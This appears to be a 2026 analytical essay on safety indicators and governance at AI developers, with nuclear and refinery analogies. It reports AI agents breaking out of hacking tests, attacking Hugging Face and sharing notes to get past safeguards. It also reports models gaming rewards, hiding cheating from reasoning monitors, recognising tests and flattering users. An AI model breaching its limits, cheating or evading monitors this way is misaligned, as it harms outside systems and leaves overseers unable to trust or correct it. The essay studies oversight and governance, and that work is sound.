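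Anthropic had acted on earlier signs. In February it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, which suggested that the model was learning to please whoever scored it. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because flawed tasks were arriving faster than staff could review them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty.

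But Anthropic concedes that this work did not cover its tests, particularly those that outside partners ran. OpenAI had the same gap. Both companies had put more effort into monitoring training and their employees' use of agents than into monitoring tests, where they had deliberately removed safeguards.

### Indicators a developer could track

These incidents suggest several hazard indicators. The table compares each with what OpenAI knew, or could have known, before 11 July.

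| Candidate indicator | Kind | Before the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Share of high-risk runs that a monitor reads | Leading | None of the ExploitGym runs had a reasoning monitor |
| Share of tasks that no model has ever solved | Leading | 198 of 898 |
| Share of dismissed alerts that a second reviewer thinks were real | Leading | Unknown; the alert of 27 June might have been one |
| Attempts to get past a restriction per 100,000 runs, by severity | Precursor | Rising during training, but nobody measured it until afterwards |
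| Time from first alert to a lasting stop | Lagging | 22 days from the June alert |

Monitor coverage looks like the best place to start, because it is easy to count and a model cannot easily influence it. Companies need to measure it separately for each type of work, because a company could monitor 95% of its runs overall and still monitor none of its hacking tests.

Tracking the share of unsolved tasks would also have given a warning. 22% of ExploitGym's tasks were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task appeared there about 47 times as often as any other task. The agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. A good test needs some very hard tasks, so the target for unsolved tasks can't be zero, but someone can check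 that each task is possible. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do this before they begin.

This indicator also has experimental support. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training and several of the company's public models did nothing as serious. The experiment shows that faulty tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, and most leading indicators in a refinery lack such causal evidence. But managers can't determine how many faulty tasks are too many from a single experiment that used such a high concentration of them.

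Reviewing dismissed alerts a second time would test the reviewers as well as the software. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. If staff dismiss 1,000 alerts a month and a colleague rechecks 100 at random without seeing the original verdict, finding five real ones would suggest that staff had wrongly dismissed about 50, which a count of confirmed alerts would omit.

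### More incidents at a lower rate

Use of AI grows so quickly that the number of incidents can rise while the rate falls. Suppose a developer records 10 incidents in 100,000 runs one month, and 30 in 500,000 a few months later. The count has tripled, but the rate has fallen by 40%, from 10 to 6 per 100,000. The rate is the better guide to whether the model's behaviour is improving, while the count shows how many times the developer had to rely on its remaining safeguards.

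Neither measure includes severity. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the earlier incidents would be expected to lead to a break-in, and that the later ones are more serious, so 1 in 200 would. The expected number of break-ins then rises fifteenfold, from 0.01 to 0.15. The risk per run triples, even though there are fewer incidents per run.

When OpenAI reviewed part of the training of the model behind the break-in, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat, but the serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. A single total would have hidden this increase, so a developer could keep a separate cumulative sum for each level of severity, using the number of runs as the measure of exposure.

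The fall in the example is also weaker evidence than it looks. The first month had so few incidents that chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 12% of the time, even if every run were independent. The runs at OpenAI were not independent, because agents in different runs were reading each other's notes.

The choice of denominator can matter even more. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or 1 in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a figure of four in 481 million, or about 1 in 120 million. The first rate is closer to the danger in a hacking test, while the second mostly reflects the volume of the models' other work. All four break-ins happened in tests that one outside partner had built, so a rate for that partner's tests would have been more useful than either.

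### When the indicator improves and the behaviour doesn't

Monitors that read a model's reasoning are useful because models often write down what they are about to do, including when they cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) warned about these monitors, describing a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the finished work that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

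If the model had cheated 100 times at the start, about 11 cases would have been silent. With the same 26% rise in cheating, about 46 of 126 cases would have been silent at the end. Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled while a monitor that looked for the usual words showed a great improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

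Training makes whatever it rewards more common, and here it rewarded reasoning that did not mention cheating, so the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Google noticed because it also measured the work itself. HSE's paired indicators rely on the same idea. A developer could read the reasoning in every run, check the finished work in a random sample, and treat a widening gap between the two as an alarm in itself. Developers should also keep their monitors out of training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors. A developer can break such a policy by accident. Anthropic found this spring that some of its training runs had unintentionally rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning.

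Other evidence suggests that models are poor at disguising their reasoning. In March 2026 researchers told models to reason under a restriction, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such restrictions in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. OpenAI's own account, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, treats this result as reassuring.

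The March result holds, but only for the models tested. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, later found to have unusually strong control, was released before the test existed. Zvi reports that by October, Gemini 4 Argon could often get past a reasoning monitor when it had a reason to, though its performance on hard tasks suffered. The March result also concerns deliberate disguise, whereas the reasoning in Google's training run changed because of what the training penalised.

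### How far the comparison with older industries holds

A reactor changes slowly, so its operator can compare this year's precursors with last year's, but an AI model may be shut down within months. OpenAI trained the model behind the break-in during May and June, then shut it down in late July. In the earlier near-miss example, a cumulative sum took four to six quarters to detect that the danger had doubled, which is longer than many AI models stay in use.

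Statistical tests work well for common misbehaviour because a developer can collect more events in a week than a refinery does in a decade. Rare, serious events are harder to assess. By the rule of three, 500,000 runs without a break-in show only that the rate is below about 6 in a million. If the next model makes 50 million runs, a rate just under that limit would allow about 300 break-ins. The next model may also behave differently, so the limit may not apply to it.

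Judging how close an incident came to disaster is harder still. The NRC uses a computer model of each reactor to estimate this, but there is no accepted equivalent for AI. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during training. That account could help predict how often an AI model will try something dangerous, but not what would happen next.

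Layered safeguards also protect less when agents share discoveries. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together in one run in a million. Suppose instead that agents can leave notes for each other and nobody repairs the gaps. After about 100 runs, one agent gets past the first safeguard and tells the rest how. Getting past the second takes about 100 more runs, and the third another 100, so on average all three have failed after 300 runs instead of a million. The nuclear calculation has no term for this, because pumps do not learn from each other's failures.

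Until a better model exists, developers could rank incidents by the safeguards that remained in place, much as METR does. The events of late June at OpenAI should have ranked high on that scale even without an outage, because agents had administrator control of a shared service, a way to communicate and no reasoning monitor watching them.

AI developers have two advantages over any refinery. The first is that their logs are unusually complete. OpenAI reconstructed much of what its agents had done to the minute and searched millions of earlier runs for the same behaviour, whereas investigators at Davis-Besse could only guess when the nozzle had cracked. The second is that developers can repeat an event under different conditions, which NASA could not do with the Challenger launch. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for customers, the tendency to attack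 infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

Complete logs help only if someone reads them, as the January break-in at Anthropic shows. Repeated tests can also be unreliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Zvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did. OpenAI improved its monitors for the retrospective review using what it had learned from the incident, so their success in finding the same behaviour is little evidence of how well they would detect something new.

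Developers could test their monitors more fairly by keeping some incidents secret from the people who build them. If METR had withheld 15 of its 44 cases, and a monitor built from the other 29 caught all 15, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the monitor would miss fewer than about 18% of similar incidents. That figure isn't very impressive, but each new incident could improve it.

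## Refused safety recommendations at AI companies

The licence for a British nuclear site specifies who gives safety advice and who must be told if the operator rejects it. Frontier AI developers mostly set these rules in their own safety policies, which they can change.

### Who advises and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, is the company's main adviser on the gravest risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), before the company deploys a new model, the group reads a report on what the model can do. If the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, the group also reads a report on the safeguards and the risk that would remain. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision.

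The same executive appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for a year at a time. The executive can also make decisions without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the policy puts it.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, but directors can reverse a refusal only if they know about it. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but the policy does not require the chief executive to record why he rejected the group's advice or to tell the committee that he did. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind its decision, but not the advice it received.

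The policy is also narrow. It tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. The harm has to be on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a recommendation about a chatbot's manner would never have to reach the group.

On 18 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the policy because its models were approaching or reaching the policy's highest danger level. Most of the text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. No new version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still relied on the existing policy on 1 September, and the company's news page, *Safety*, lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's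 *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes a safety review at each stage of a model's development, with possible further review by the Safety Advisory Group.

In the meantime OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. Under the 2025 text, the company had to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Those rules still applied when OpenAI decided to release the model, though it had already decided to replace them.

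The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the underlying report and any internal or external feedback. The trust has no financial stake in the company and elects part of the board. This arrangement handles a refused recommendation better than OpenAI's, because the board and the trust receive any objection along with the decision. Anthropic has since issued version 3.0, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit and seven outside experts graded nine companies, criticises it for retreating from earlier commitments to pause.

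Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework left approval of safety plans to "appropriate" company councils and named several that might give it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

### Whether leaders should be able to overrule the advisers

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The argument for this is that the chief executive is responsible for revenue and release dates as well as safety, much as the plant managers at Richmond and Davis-Besse were responsible for both commercial goals and safety.

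But with a veto, the group would still depend on the chief executive, who chooses its members and its chair. The chair makes the group's final decisions. An executive who could no longer overrule these advisers could still decline to reappoint them. The group can also be wrong, and a board or a court can hold one named executive responsible more easily than a committee.

Removing the chief executive's power to overrule the group would also treat opposite kinds of override alike. Holding back a model that the group would release adds caution and needs little checking, whereas releasing one that the group would hold back means accepting a risk on behalf of many other people. OpenAI could leave the final decision with its chief executive but require him, before releasing a model against the group's recommendation, to send his reasons to the board committee and wait five working days. The rule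 would add little burden if such overrides are rare, and the committee ought to know if they are common. The policy doesn't require OpenAI to publish how often they happen, so outsiders can't tell.

Giving the board sole power to appoint and remove the group's members would also help. Otherwise, even with a strong rule about overrides, the chief executive could replace them within a year.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

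The best-documented case of an AI company going ahead with a release despite its testers' doubts concerns a much less dangerous model. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

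OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. The company believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model. Some of them reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly named flattery and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. It considered holding the update back based only on the staff's impressions, but decided to launch because users had responded well.

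By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call".

In OpenAI's account, testers voiced a misgiving but none asked for a delay, and managers then chose between launching and waiting. The managers therefore overrode a recommendation only in a loose sense, and a rule that covered only formal recommendations would have missed the case. Similarly, a chemical plant can avoid explaining its decision if its hazard team writes "consider" in a recommendation.

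OpenAI mainly misjudged what its user trial could reveal. The trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the model's flattery could have raised the score. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers say something feels off with 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. After such a comment, the chance of a fault is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.135), or about 31%. A good trial result lowers that chance to about 13% if it is three times as likely for a sound update as for a faulty one. If it is equally likely for both, the chance stays at 31%. The trial may therefore have given managers no evidence against the testers' concerns, even if they thought it did.

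OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is people's impressions and user trials look good. These sensible changes shift some of the burden of proof to whoever wants to launch. But in its account, OpenAI didn't name the person who made the launch decision or assign anyone outside the launch process to review the next one.

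### Warnings about monitoring and security

A more serious refusal was reported in September 2026, though there is less public evidence for it. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* describes emails in which two employees told executives, months before the agents broke into Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

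OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told The New York Times that the company takes all such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the comments the newspaper printed, he doesn't address the email exchange. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, but its reporters saw the messages.

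If the report is right, the break-in followed both a failure to connect warning signs and an earlier decision by executives to turn down advice about monitoring. Without monitors, the later signs were harder to connect.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), five people said employees had taken security worries to OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The employees mainly feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's secrets. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Two people said OpenAI had begun to change its approach.

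OpenAI's leaders do sometimes accept inconvenient advice. In late September they announced that they would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that the company's researchers had raised. That was a real sacrifice for a company racing its competitors, but it came two months after the break-in, while regulators and reporters were watching. It is therefore weak evidence of how managers treat warnings under ordinary conditions.

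Nearly all the documented cases come from OpenAI. This may reflect how the company is run, or that more of its employees have talked to reporters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, told The New York Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, but that its rivals were not much better.

### The Preparedness team and three dismissals

The Safety Advisory Group depends on other people to measure what a model can do. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists, as *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted in an update the next day.

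Both sides could be partly right, since a company can keep a team's name while moving much of its work elsewhere. When managers refuse a recommendation, it matters most whether the people who write the reports on capabilities and safeguards answer to someone other than the managers who set release dates. Davis-Besse no longer had such an independent group when workers found the hole. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing how many people assess catastrophic risks, whom they report to and what other duties they have.

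Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They allege that the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers have described, and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

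Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without the evidence from the investigation, but the complaint in the researchers' open letter matters whichever account is right. Korbak was METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during that investigation, and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They ask the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Unclear rules most discourage cautious people, whom a company needs to report problems.

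### What the rules require

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Neither the law nor the code specifically requires a company to record a refused recommendation, and the other main American measures add little on this point.

| Rule | Main duties | What happens to a refused recommendation |
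|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No general duty to record or publish it; some staff warnings must get an answer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | A refusal is not an incident, so it need not be reported |
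| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Have an independent audit every year | An auditor may find it if the company kept a record |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of the most capable models | The company explains why it accepted the risk, but need not list advice it turned down |
| White House accord, voluntary | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Depends on standards for internal controls, due by 31 January 2027 |

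SB 53 comes closest to giving an employee a right to an answer. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel for warnings, send monthly updates on their response to the person who raised the warning, and show the warnings and responses to directors every quarter. But only staff whose job is to handle the risk of critical incidents can use the channel, and they must believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a serious danger from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The GPT-4o testers could not have used it to report a model that felt slightly off. The law also protects warnings to the authorities and to responsible people inside the company, but not to an outside research group such as METR.

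Another provision of SB 53 could be more useful. It sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If a company's framework required leaders to record their reasons for refusing safety advice, California could enforce that promise, and an Illinois auditor would have a specific commitment to check. But a company can avoid the penalty by promising less, and the Future of Life Institute already finds that published frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide.

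The EU code has the advantage that companies that sign it must explain to an official body, the AI Office, how they decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' views informed the decision. The AI Office could reasonably follow up by asking whether anyone inside the company had advised against proceeding.

### A register of refused recommendations

A developer could fill much of this gap by keeping a register of safety concerns, without waiting for a new law. An entry would open whenever someone whose job includes testing or safety raised a concern about a launch, a training run or a test, even without a recommendation. A named manager would have to answer before the work went ahead. The entry would close once the manager had accepted the advice and somebody else had checked the result, but it would stay open if the manager refused.

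The table gives the main fields and fills them in for GPT-4o. Entries marked "suggested" are invented, and the others follow OpenAI's account.

| Field | Rule | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | In the adviser's own words, which nobody else may edit | The behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Action requested | The adviser may leave it blank | Suggested: wait until testers can say what is wrong |
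| Decision | By a named manager, before work proceeds | Launch; the account names nobody |
| Reason | With rough figures for probability, harm and cost | Good test results, and users liked it |
| Could this evidence have revealed the problem? | Yes or no, with an explanation | No: nothing measured flattery |
| Interim protection | Compulsory for every refusal | Suggested: release to a tenth of users for a week while testers read a sample of conversations |
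| Reviewer and deadline | Someone outside the launch team, within two working days | Suggested: a member of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Expiry date | At most 30 days after the refusal | Suggested: the end of that week |
| Outside reader | Sees every refusal within a month | Suggested: an independent auditor |

The question about the evidence is probably the most valuable line, because anyone answering it would have had to notice that the user trial could not detect flattery.

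A reviewer might still have approved the GPT-4o launch, because a vague misgiving is a weak reason to stop. The interim protection would then have been the main limit on harm. Staff recognised the problem within about three days, so a release to a tenth of users would have exposed roughly a tenth as many people before OpenAI withdrew it.

When a refusal expires, the recommended action should take effect unless a manager signs a new refusal based on current evidence. Under most arrangements today, a refusal lasts until someone makes the effort to object again. For example, executives turned down the warnings about monitoring months before July 2026. With a 30-day limit, one of them would have had to sign a new refusal in the 30 days before the break-in, after an OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet against the rules. The executive might not have known about that, but a reviewer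 who asked for current evidence would have had a fair chance of finding out.

### Secrets, speed and lawsuits

As with chemical plants, a public list of refusals could help an attacker. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems. They told The New York Times that it could have let them read the company's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The register would therefore need its own system and a short list of readers. The public could see only totals, such as how many refusals were open, how many had expired and how serious they were.

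Naming an outside reader in advance would also protect employees, because they would no longer have to judge for themselves what they could show an outsider, at least about the concerns in the register.

Speed matters because AI companies release updates far more often than refineries shut down for maintenance. A company with 200 launches and major tests a year, and five concerns about each, would spend about 330 hours writing and answering entries at 20 minutes per entry. If managers refused one in ten and each review took three hours, that would add 300 hours. The total is less than half of one person's working year. The delays could be a bigger problem than the paperwork, since up to 100 refusals a year would each delay a launch or test by up to two days. Managers would need an exception for emergencies, such as an urgent security repair, with the entry due a day later.

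Legal exposure is a harder problem. The Future of Life Institute notes that families have brought a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged suicide. The families' lawyers would ask for any register entry in which a manager dismissed a warning. A company that expected this could tell staff to raise concerns only in conversation, or send everything through its lawyers to keep it confidential. But some of this exposure already exists, because refusals leave traces in emails like the ones reporters saw. A register would add the manager's reasons, which help the company when they are good. Lawmakers could also give entries the protection that the NTSB's accident reports have in court.

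### Who would read it

Britain's nuclear regulator has inspectors who can judge whether an operator's reasons for refusing a recommendation make sense. No government has a comparable body for AI with long experience of inspecting developers. For now, an auditor chosen and paid by the company would probably review its reasons. The auditor should report to the board's safety committee as well as to management, and only the board should be able to dismiss it.

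An auditor could do much of the job without being able to predict what a model will do. The auditor wouldn't need special expertise to see that a refusal has expired, that the interim protection never started or that the reason given doesn't address the concern. The auditor could bring in specialists from groups such as METR for the technical disputes. OpenAI reported in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, so some of the necessary access may soon be in place.

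The auditor's hardest task would be to find the concerns that never reached the register. Confidential interviews with a random sample of staff would give an estimate of how many are missing. Suppose the register contains 60 concerns, and the interviews turn up 40, of which 24 are already in it. Staff then seem to be recording about 60% of their concerns, so there are roughly 100 in all, and 40 are missing from the register. This method assumes that recorded and unrecorded concerns are equally likely to come up in an interview. If staff who are too frightened to use the register also keep quiet in the interviews, the real number missing is higher.
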